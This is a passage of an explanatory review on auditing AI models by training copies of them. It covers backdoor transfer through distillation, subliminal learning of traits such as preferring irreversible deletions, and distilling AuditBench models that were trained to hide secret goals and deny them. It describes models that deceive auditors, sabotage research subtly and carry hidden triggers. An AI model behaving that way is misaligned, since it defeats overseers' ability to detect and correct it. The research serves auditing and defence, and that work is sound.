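In the first studies of copying reinforcement-learning agents, researchers watched the agents rather than questioning them. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, recorded between 1,000 and 5,000 steps of agents balancing a pole on a cart. Their copies learned from the recordings and then practised the task for rewards, which can remove mistakes learned from the original. To see whether copy and original shared weaknesses, Behzadan and Hsu looked for small changes to the observations that altered the copy's action, then tried the same changes on the original. The table shows how many of these changes also altered the original's action in an episode of 500 steps.

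| Original's training algorithm | 1,000 steps recorded | 2,500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

For all three agents, using more recordings led to more weaknesses shared by the copy and the original. The number of shared weaknesses is only an indirect sign of how faithful a copy is, because it also depends on how easy the copy is to mislead.

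Chen and colleagues found that, in the same pole-balancing task, a copy's action probabilities were very close to the original's in 97% of situations (a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.05). Another agent trained from scratch with the original's algorithm behaved quite differently, so the similarity came from imitation and not just from performing the same task.

Chen and colleagues' method depended on finding out how the original had been trained. They trained 250 agents with five algorithms, then trained a classifier to recognise the algorithm from a sequence of actions. In the pole-balancing task, the classifier was right 82% of the time on average. Copies trained with the same algorithm as the original often earned as much reward as it did, while copies trained with a different one rarely did. Chen and colleagues also repeated the imitation until a copy matched the original's reward,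 which an auditor shouldn't do without also checking fidelity.

The researchers also copied agents whose developers had planted a particular sequence of actions for five situations that never arise in normal play. The copies performed as well as the originals in normal play but did not reproduce the planted sequence, because watching normal play gave the copier no examples of it. An auditor with query access could have put the agent into those situations, but only by knowing or guessing what they were.

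Later work has tried to improve copying by using knowledge of the original's design and by querying it. *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (2023) assumes that the copier knows the optimisation problem used to design a controller. The copier uses this knowledge to generate candidate controllers, then picks out the closest ones using a few observed actions. This worked with a limited number of observations in two sets of simulated tasks. An auditor who knows how an agent was built could similarly need much less data. A survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes a newer method, Stealthy Imitation, that recovers a policy's function through queries, but concludes that research on extracting such agents remains limited.

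For an agent that takes many steps, an auditor with query access can also use DAgger, which involves querying the original for the action it would take in situations the copy has reached.

### A blinded audit of stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (November 2026), Liu and Yang tested how much an auditor can find out through queries alone. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. This gave them eight clean models, and they made three flawed versions of each, for a total of 32.

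Each flawed model had one of three kinds of flaw:

- The model predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with a particular visual defect. The shift was one unit of log-odds, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- The model reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age.
- The predicted risk jumped or dropped at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 179.

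The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could send the model any invented patients and see the exact log-odds, but not the model's internals. It didn't know which models had flaws. It audited each model three times, and a typical audit took 16 minutes. Each time, it had to list the model's problems and write a *surrogate*, a simpler formula that imitates the model. A program judged the answers by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

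The surrogates were very faithful, with a mean R² of 0.976, meaning that they reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds across test patients. A surrogate fitted by a human analyst reached 0.959. GPT-6 Astra did worst on the neural networks, with a mean of 0.941. Giving it the weights of the two clean networks helped only slightly, with an R² of 0.951 compared with 0.947 through queries.

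It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. All three misses were on one model, whose reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of any that Liu and Yang reversed. The three audits of each model always gave the same result for the planted flaw, so the 72 audits amount to 24 independent cases, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%.

It reported too many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. They then looked into why.

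| Result | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 |
| Real, but too small to pass | 412 |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Most of the failures were therefore real features of the models, typically small steps in predicted risk. Of all checkable reports, 15% had no visible basis. Liu and Yang set these categories after seeing the results, so the split is less reliable than the 60% figure. The long lists are still a drawback for someone using the audit. On the clean models, 21 of 24 audits reported at least one problem, so a report didn't show that a model had a planted flaw. The order of the list was more informative. In 68 of the 69 cases where GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first.

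A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw, gave the script the list of established risk factors and built it around the same measures as the check. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw. The study shows that both can find a kind of flaw they have been told to look for, but it does not show what a language model would find without being told.

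The study doesn't test rare behaviour either. Each planted subgroup contained 6% to 13% of patients, and the arbitrary steps affected about a quarter of patients or more. One reversal affected only the 1% of patients who were unconscious, and GPT-6 Astra found it every time. But that flaw was very large, and it depended on a single yes-or-no input that the auditor could switch on at will. The models had 25 inputs, 21 of them yes-or-no, and a program can try all 1,330 ways to pick three of those 21. A refund agent reads free text, so an auditor can't list every phrase that might trigger a fault. The agent's answers are also partly random, while the stroke models always returned the same exact number for the same inputs.

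A surrogate can have a high R² despite such a loss. If a model's log-odds have a variance of 1 across patients, missing a one-unit shift that affects one patient in 1,000 lowers the surrogate's R² by only 0.001.

GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships between patients' characteristics and outcomes that it had found in the clean models. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. A faithful copy of a model includes the noise the model learned, so an accurate account of the model can still be wrong about patients.

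### When a surrogate can measure a gap between groups

Predicting individual answers well doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the difference between two groups. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a language model that scores comments for toxicity. For each group that comments might target, the researchers calculated the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The disparity is the difference between the two groups' probabilities. They had trained the model to have a disparity of about 0.14.

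A second language model, trained as a surrogate on the audited model's scores, came close to the true disparity only after roughly 500 to 750 queries. With fewer queries, it often identified the worse-treated group but got the size of the disparity badly wrong, even though its scores were fairly close to the audited model's on average. The disparity depends on how comments rank within each group, and small errors in the scores can change many rankings.

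Hartmann and colleagues therefore use two surrogates instead of one. After each batch of answers, they look for the surrogates with the largest and smallest possible disparity that fit all the answers so far. The audited model's true disparity should lie between theirs. They then query the model on the inputs where the two surrogates' outputs differ most. The COMPAS analysis similarly considered a range of models that fit the scores, but nobody could query COMPAS for more.

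They compared this method with random sampling balanced across groups. In a second test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged people's occupations from short biographies, and the disparity was between women and men. The table shows the average number of queries each method needed.

| Task | Allowed error | Two surrogates | Balanced random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
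| Toxic comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving was much smaller for the commercial model, where the method did worse than random sampling for the first 100 or so queries. The true disparity in the biographies was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate with an error of 0.05 would be useless. The two surrogates' range contained the true value more than 95% of the time for the comments, but less often for the biographies, where the surrogates were very different from the audited model. Hartmann and colleagues say an auditor should treat the range in such cases as a guide, not a guarantee.

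### Why build a copy if the auditor can ask the original?

An auditor who can question an agent has little reason to copy it to measure a single, common behaviour. If a refund agent mishandles 2% of claims, the auditor can estimate that rate to within about 0.9 percentage points by sending it 1,000 test claims. A copy trained on the same 1,000 answers would add its own errors and no new information about the agent.

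A copy can save money when the auditor has many more questions than the budget allows. If each test conversation with the refund agent costs 50 cents, sending it 100,000 invented requests would cost $50,000. The auditor could instead spend $2,500 on 5,000 conversations, train a copy on those and the logs, and try the 100,000 requests on the copy. If the copy mishandles 200, sending those to the original costs another $100. Computing costs reduce the saving. Hartmann and colleagues' method used four to six hours on a graphics processor per audit.

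If the auditor checks each result on the original, the copy's false alarms waste queries but don't become false findings. Liu and Yang recommend a similar division of work, in which a language model proposes problems and a program checks each one on the audited model. But checking won't reveal faults that the copy lacks, because the auditor won't know to send the original the requests that would trigger them. To miss fewer of these faults, the auditor can train several copies and use some queries on requests where the copies disagree and others on requests chosen without any copy.

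Readability is a weaker reason to make a copy than it seems. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates in the stroke study had a median of 128 terms, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician couldn't understand one at a glance. The analyst's surrogate had 42 terms but was less faithful. A copy of a language-model agent is another neural network, so nobody can read it like a formula. An auditor who wants something readable could fit a small decision tree to one narrow decision, such as whether to pay, and use queries to find cases where the tree is wrong.

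A copy also lets other people repeat and extend an audit if the provider updates the agent or withdraws access. Stored answers are enough to recheck the original findings, and they are more reliable than a copy because they came from the agent itself. The copy is useful for new questions about the old version. Nobody can check the copy's new answers against that version any more, so the first auditor should set aside a varied sample of the original's answers that no copy has trained on. Later auditors can use that sample to test the copy on requests similar to their own.

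## Which hidden behaviours pass into a copy, and which are lost?

Suppose the refund agent has three traits that its operator doesn't know about. It pays any claim that contains a certain code word. When a request leaves it a choice, it tends to pick an action that can't be undone. It is also able to write commands that alter the retailer's database, though it never does. All three traits can be missing from 50,000 ordinary transcripts, but some are more likely than others to pass into a copy trained on those transcripts.

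To study which hidden behaviours a copy inherits, researchers plant a behaviour in a teacher model and train a student model on teacher outputs that don't show it. The teacher stands for the original agent and the student for the copy.

### Behaviours that need a trigger

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models to refuse any request containing a trigger. Their most successful trigger was a set of three common words, "name", "difference" and "many", scattered through the request. These teacher models refused 99% to 100% of requests that contained it.

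Each teacher then answered 3,000 ordinary instructions and continued 3,000 lists of numbers. Students trained either on the resulting text or on the teacher's probabilities for each token, and none saw an example of the backdoor. The table shows the refusal rate on requests with a trigger, averaged over four students.

| Training data | Common-word trigger | Average of four triggers |
|---|---|---|
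| None (base models) | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Number lists, text | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Number lists, probabilities | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary instructions, text | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary instructions, probabilities | 57.5% | 31.0% |

Students trained on text refused about as rarely as their base models. Students trained on probabilities for ordinary instructions refused 57.5% of requests containing the common-word trigger, and about 22% of requests containing each of the other triggers (a made-up word and two five-digit numbers). Most of these figures come from a single training run.

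Text carries so little of the signal because the teacher behaves almost normally when the trigger is absent. Suppose that planting the backdoor raised the chance of opening an ordinary answer with a refusal from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The text of 3,000 answers would contain about three refusals, while the teacher's probabilities would show the tenfold increase at the start of every answer. If the increase were slightly larger whenever a request contained the word "many", a student trained on the probabilities could also learn which words matter. This probably explains why the trigger made of common words transferred best.

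The students that inherited the backdoor never used the teacher's refusal sentence, so a search for that sentence would have found nothing. Some gave made-up reasons for refusing; when a prompt asking for an SQL query contained the invented word BadMagic, one student replied that BadMagic wasn't valid SQL. An auditor could easily mistake that for sensible error checking.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, varied how much of the training data contained the trigger, the meaningless string "tq". When none of the 3,000 training prompts contained it, students in three model families treated "tq" like any other odd string, even though they trained on the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals in the teacher's exact words. Mansurov and colleagues' students would also have scored zero by that measure, so this result need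 not contradict the 57.5%.

When 150 of the 3,000 prompts ended in "tq", students in all three families learned to refuse requests with that ending. But they didn't always match their teachers on other requests. The three Gemma teachers also refused 44%, 84% and 89% of requests with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those, compared with 85% to 88% when "tq" came last. The Qwen teachers refused after almost any odd two-letter ending, while their students refused 95% of the time after "tq" and 44% after other strings.

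Sumit and colleagues also trained students with human-written answers instead of a teacher's for the other 2,850 prompts. The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor nearly as well from the 150 examples alone, and only the Qwen student, the smallest, needed the teacher's answers.

A copy of the refund agent could learn the code word if enough transcripts contained it, but the auditor could then find the suspicious payments in the log without the copy. The copy adds only a prediction of when else the code word would work, and that prediction depends on where the word appeared in the transcripts. If customers always typed it at the end of a message, the copy might not respond to it in the first line, where the original would still pay.

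A tendency tied to a topic may behave like a backdoor, appearing only when that topic comes up. That may be why Yu and colleagues' student models didn't inherit DeepSeek's censorship, since the teacher was answering questions about finance, which didn't trigger it.

### Tendencies that affect ordinary outputs

A general preference can slightly change every answer, even unrelated ones, as Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment. A teacher model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers. The researchers filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a student model on what remained, and the student came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurred with code and written reasoning, but mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

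Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation, which assumes that both models have the same starting weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Let θ₀ be those weights and θ₀ + d the teacher's weights, where d is a small change that includes the love of owls. On any training input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If training reduces half the squared difference, one step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

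dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Training on sampled text moves the student in a similar direction on average, but with much more noise. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because it has a different J and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activations. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's along nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the preference. The explanation also predicts which preferences pass on. For four of the 16 animals tested, shifting the activations directly did not produce the preference, and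 the students did not acquire it either.

A hidden preference can disappear when a copy is tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In one test, the system prompt during training identified the student as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to questions about animals. This fell to 13.0% with an empty prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. An auditor who trains a copy with one system prompt and tests it with another could therefore miss such a preference.

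Nief and colleagues also found that the effect vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA). Tang and colleagues later produced the effect while training all the weights, though in a model of only 160 million parameters.

Even if a tendency passes to the copy, it can be much weaker there than in the original. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened, to varying degrees, two chat models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. They then had these models answer 1,000 harmless prompts and trained student models, built on the same base models, on the answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with.

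| Weakening of the teacher | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

Konig and colleagues define the *transfer ratio* as the student's increase in compliance divided by the teacher's. It is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61 for the most weakened Qwen teacher and 0.07 for the Llama teacher weakened by 0.15. An auditor who examined the copy of that Llama teacher would find 5% compliance and might conclude that the original was nearly safe, although the original complied 45% of the time.

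A copy may also acquire a tendency related to the original's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer between 30 traits and found consistent clusters of related traits, although the transfer of any single trait varied a lot.

### Copies with a different base model

An auditor often doesn't know the original's base model, so it matters whether tendencies can pass between different base models. Evidence from Blank and colleagues suggests that they can't easily pass through lists of numbers. Shifting an OLMo model's activations towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

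Tang and colleagues tested transfer directly, using small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design. They trained many students on numbers generated by teachers that favoured a particular animal, then counted the students whose preference for that animal was stronger than every control student's. The table shows the share of runs that passed this test and, among those, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

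| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Hidden behaviours can therefore pass between models that don't share a base model, but the transfer was much weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language. When students trained on the teacher's probabilities for text the students had generated, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage, but an auditor with only logs can't use that method.

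Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and the OLMo students 5% to 36%. Someone reading the lists one at a time would have seen nothing unusual.

Ordinary prose seems to carry more hidden behaviour between different models. In *Imprinting* (2026), Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people to reach its goals, and another to avoid that risk. These two teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers trained student models on only the correct answers. The students were smaller models from other families and an older Qwen model. The table shows how often the teachers and two of the students avoided harm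 in tests where doing so conflicted with a business goal.

| Teacher's training | Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards accepting harm | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| None | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Towards avoiding harm | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |

Both students kept the teachers' ranking, although none of the questions concerned safety. With teachers from the Mistral family, the effect was weaker and the Granite students barely differed. The students' compliance with openly harmful requests was also not consistently related to the teacher, so the tendency that passed on was fairly specific.

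To find the signal, Tang and Yen looked for tokens where the two teachers would have continued the same text differently. These made up about 2% of the answers and were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of training reduced the gap between the two Granite students by 59% and between the two Qwen students by 29%. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the gap. A copy trained on transcripts that were paraphrased to protect customers' privacy may therefore keep some of these tendencies, but auditors should avoid correcting or tidying the agent's wording where possible.

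### Agents that prefer irreversible actions

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an audit from logs. The researchers trained a teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or producing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "clean", and used the remaining plans to train a student from the same base model.

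The student was given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose between destructive actions and reversible ones. It chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The rate varied widely across the three training runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

Some of the increase was unrelated to deletion. The teacher's plans were much shorter than the base model's and went straight to an action, which may have taught the student to act before investigating. Dang and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of control student. One learned from a teacher trained on unrelated harmless tasks. The other, the *format-matched control*, learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. The researchers also ran a second test in which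 the tools worked and the agent could look things up before acting.

| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Episodes ending in destruction, working tools |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The gap between the last two rows, 23 to 29 percentage points, is the best estimate of the effect of the teacher's preference for deletion. The tendency also appeared in larger models. Students with 32 billion parameters chose a destructive action first 22.8% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the untrained model. When a Qwen student learned from the Llama teacher, the average rate rose only from 16.2% to 25.5%, and one of the three runs fell to 3.6%.

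The evidence from more realistic tasks is weak. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the planted tendency was to give every user full permission to read, change and run a file. The student did this first in 2 of the 26 tasks where it set permissions, compared with none of 85 for the untrained model. Dang and colleagues ran this test only once and don't base their conclusion on it.

They couldn't establish what carried the preference. The visible actions in the remaining plans were milder than those in the format-matched control's data, so a student that only copied them should have become more cautious. The filter itself may have contributed. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans, and which tasks remained could reveal something about the teacher. But it kept most of the larger teachers' plans, and the tendency still passed to their students.

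An auditor wouldn't filter the refund transcripts this way, but the experiment is still relevant because routine requests may never give the agent occasion to do anything destructive. It also shows that the number of reversible alternatives can affect how well a test distinguishes the student from the untrained model. With one alternative, the test barely distinguished them, as the untrained model chose destruction 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%. With ten, the figures were 1.4% and 37.1%.

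Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to prefer deletion only when a task contained a trigger phrase. Its students inherited none of this preference. That fits the other results for text, although the teacher had learned the behaviour less firmly.

### Abilities the original doesn't show

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with standard methods. A little further training on Korean quickly restored the ability, so it must still have been in the weights.

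The researchers then trained a network with random starting weights to match the suppressed model's output probabilities. The new network reproduced the English but was much slower than the suppressed model to relearn Korean, in some cases almost as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. They found the same when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract. The method worked less well when the suppression was incomplete. One suppressed model still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, and the network trained to match it relearned those operations faster than networks trained to match better-suppressed models.

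Lee and colleagues also took the model trained on both English and Korean and trained it to match a model trained only on English, until their outputs were almost the same. The first model still relearned Korean quickly. Two models can therefore behave almost identically but differ in abilities they don't show, depending on the weights they started from.

A copy of the refund agent would normally start from a pretrained model. If that base model can alter a database, the copy probably can too, whether or not the original agent can. Ordinary refund conversations won't teach the copy this ability if the base model lacks it. Further training that brings out the ability in the copy therefore tests the base model rather than the original agent, unless the auditor has built the copy specifically to expose concealment.

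Abilities that nobody has suppressed can partly pass to a copy through unrelated text. Mansurov and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher on science questions and had it write number lists. A smaller Qwen student trained on those lists improved from 50.0% to 56.3% on new science questions, while a student of the unmodified teacher fell to 47.4%. Gemma students hardly improved on the same test, but they had less room to improve.

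### Losses that a good score can hide

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers judge students mainly by a headline score and assume that everything else came along with it. Let T be the teacher, S the student and c some other property, such as knowing when not to answer. Wang defines the loss in that property as

Δ_c = E[d_c(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x))], averaged over inputs x that test c,

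where φ_c measures the property in each model's response and d_c is the difference between the two measurements. Wang cites a study of code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed.

The paper groups such losses into nine kinds, including poorer calibration, changes in what the model refuses, and the loss of rare responses. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) also notes that compressing a model can change its social biases without affecting standard scores. Faults can also pass into the copy. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that student models picked up their teachers' errors disproportionately, and more so when training relied more heavily on the teacher.

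Wang proposes that developers publish a *Distillation Loss Statement*, which lists the properties that matter for the intended use, how the student compares with the teacher on each, and which losses the developer accepts. An auditor could attach a similar statement to a copy, but would have to leave much of it blank. Comparing the copy with the teacher on a property requires the teacher's responses to inputs that test that property, and a log may contain few of those.

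### Clean copies and tainted copies

A clean copy doesn't prove that the original is clean, and it is weaker evidence when the hidden behaviour rarely passes into copies. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the refund agent has a backdoor, and that only one in 100 copies trained on ordinary transcripts would inherit it. If agents without backdoors always produced clean copies, a clean copy would lower the 20% only to 19.8%. For a broad tendency that passed into two out of three copies, a clean copy would lower it to about 8%. These transfer rates are made up, and an auditor would have to estimate the real ones using practice agents with the same kind of hidden behaviour.

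A harmful tendency in the copy doesn't prove that the original has it. The tendency may come from the copy's base model, as with the untrained Qwen model that already chose a destructive action first 16.2% of the time. It may also come from the form of the training data. Dang and colleagues' student reached 16.4% after learning from a harmless teacher, so an auditor who compared it only with the same model before training, at 1.2%, would have wrongly concluded that the teacher was harmful.

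The auditor can build a better control without access to the original. To do this, the auditor has a model known to lack the tendency handle the same kinds of request, with the same tools and format, and trains a second set of copies on its transcripts. Both sets should start from the same base model and use the same settings. If the original's copies show the tendency clearly more often than the control copies, the original's transcripts probably contributed to it, though the two agents may also differ in other ways that matter.

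Each set needs several copies, because random variation in training can be as large as the effect. When Dang and colleagues removed a single plan from their training data, one student's rate of destructive first actions rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Given the spread they found between runs, an average over three copies has a margin of error of more than 60 percentage points, and an auditor would need about 14 copies to reduce it to 15 points.

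## Can a copy reveal what the original conceals?

An auditor might want a copy of an agent even if they can question the original freely. Suppose the refund agent sometimes opens other customers' files, recognises most audits, and denies the habit when asked. Testing it directly would then find nothing wrong. A copy trained on the agent's everyday work might pick up the habit without becoming as good at hiding it, so the auditor could examine the copy instead.

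*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an early version of this argument. Suppose a capable model sabotages research too subtly for people to notice, and a weaker, honest student model learns to imitate recordings of that work. At first the student is honest but doesn't understand the sabotage. By the end it understands the sabotage well enough to reproduce it, but may also lie about it. Somewhere in between, it probably understands the sabotage and would still admit to it. The essay suggests saving the most suspicious recordings until late in training, and questioning the student in a format unlike the recordings. The argument depends on the recordings being the only source of the student's deception.

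In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) turned the idea into a method. They expect a harmful aim to leave traces in a model's answers to everyday questions, and to pass through subliminal learning to a student model trained on those answers. Everyday answers contain little about how to recognise or evade an audit, so that skill should pass on less easily. If the aim doesn't pass on either, the developer still gets a more capable model that remains honest. The method fails only if the student inherits both the aim and enough skill to hide it.

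### Fourteen models trained to keep a secret

No available test model reliably evades audits on its own, so Prasanna and colleagues used models from AuditBench, which were trained to keep a secret. Sheshadri and colleagues made these models in two stages. They first planted a behaviour by training each model on either 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 that has the behaviour, or 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it and 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained the models to hide the behaviour. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. The researchers trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers, along with conversations that showed the behaviour (supervised fine-tuning). They trained others with KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say.

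The main experiment used 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned their behaviour from documents and their secrecy from supervised fine-tuning. One flattered every user, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia in discussions of policy. The procedure was as follows:

1. Each teacher answered ordinary chat prompts from a public collection called Alpaca.
2. A student trained on the teacher's output probabilities for those answers, starting from the unmodified Llama model. Training ran for 2,000 steps of 16 answers each.
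3. At 35 checkpoints during training, the researchers asked the student 50 questions, such as what made it different from other AI assistants, four times each.
4. A judge model that knew the planted behaviour counted the answers that described it. Merely showing the behaviour didn't count as a confession.

The student saw only the teacher's 20 most probable tokens at each position. Let pₖ be the teacher's probability for the k-th of these tokens, qₖ the student's, and s the sum of the 20 values of pₖ. The loss at each position is

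L = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ − (1 − s) ln(1 − Σ qₖ).

The student therefore learns the probability of each of the 20 tokens and the total probability of all the others, whereas a transcript contains none of these probabilities.

The researchers asked the questions under three system prompts and took each student's highest confession rate across the 35 checkpoints. The highest of 35 measurements tends to be high partly by luck, so they also estimated what the teachers would have scored with 35 attempts each.

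| System prompt | Teachers | Teachers, best of 35 | Students, best of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the model's name | 4.4% | 6.1% | 16.1% |
| Mentions a secret goal and asks for openness | 6.9% | 9.5% | 40.2% |
| Orders the model to state its goal and never deny having one | 21.8% | 26.3% | 64.7% |

Chance explains only a small part of the difference. For a few behaviours, the student's confession rate rose early in training and then fell. Prasanna and colleagues think these students learned the behaviour quickly and learned to hide it more slowly. The fall largely disappeared when the teachers had never been trained to hide the behaviour, which supports this explanation.

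### Checking the confessions

A model told to name its secret goal may invent one. To test for this, the researchers ran the same procedure with a teacher that had no planted behaviour, and scored its student's answers against all 14 behaviours planted in other teachers. Under the most demanding prompt, the student falsely confessed to each of 12 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time. It confessed to the other two, seeking an emotional bond with users and self-promotion, 16.5% of the time each. Students whose teachers did have those two behaviours confessed to them 100% and 97% of the time, respectively. Many of the false confessions came from the prompt, since the Llama model produced them 9% and 6.5% of the time before any training.

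The judge in these tests was told what to look for, but a real auditor wouldn't be. The researchers therefore gave another model randomly selected answers and asked it to describe any hidden behaviour. The table shows how often it got at least the topic right from three answers.

| System prompt | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the model's name | 25% | 39% |
| Mentions a secret goal and asks for openness | 21% | 61% |
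| Orders the model to state its goal and never deny having one | 38% | 78% |

Giving the auditor more answers narrowed the gap between teachers and students. Under the most demanding prompt, an auditor with 20 answers identified the topic 80% of the time for teachers and 87% for students. With 50 answers, it described the exact behaviour more often for teachers (62%) than for students (49%). The students' confessions were often slightly wrong. For example, one teacher praised only the work of Anthropic's researchers, but its student often claimed to favour anyone working on AI safety.

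False alarms are a bigger problem for an audit. When the auditor read 50 answers from the harmless teacher's student under the most demanding prompt, it concluded only 18% of the time that there was no hidden behaviour. It usually reported a vague aim of keeping users engaged. The prompt that draws out the most confessions therefore also leads the auditor to accuse most harmless models, so an auditor should give weight only to a specific behaviour that harmless controls don't also describe.

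The choice of checkpoint also favoured the students. The blind auditor saw answers from the checkpoint with the most true confessions, a checkpoint the researchers could identify only because they knew the behaviour. A real auditor would have to examine all 35 checkpoints and could get a false alarm at each.

The researchers also tested whether the students' confessions came from examples of the behaviour in their training data. The share of the teachers' answers that displayed it ranged from about 0.01% to more than 80%. Removing all those answers didn't significantly change how often the students confessed. One behaviour, becoming more excitable as a conversation goes on, couldn't appear in the data because every training conversation had only one reply. The students of the teacher with this behaviour still confessed more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. This suggests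 that most of what the students learned about their teachers came through subliminal learning.

### Where the method failed

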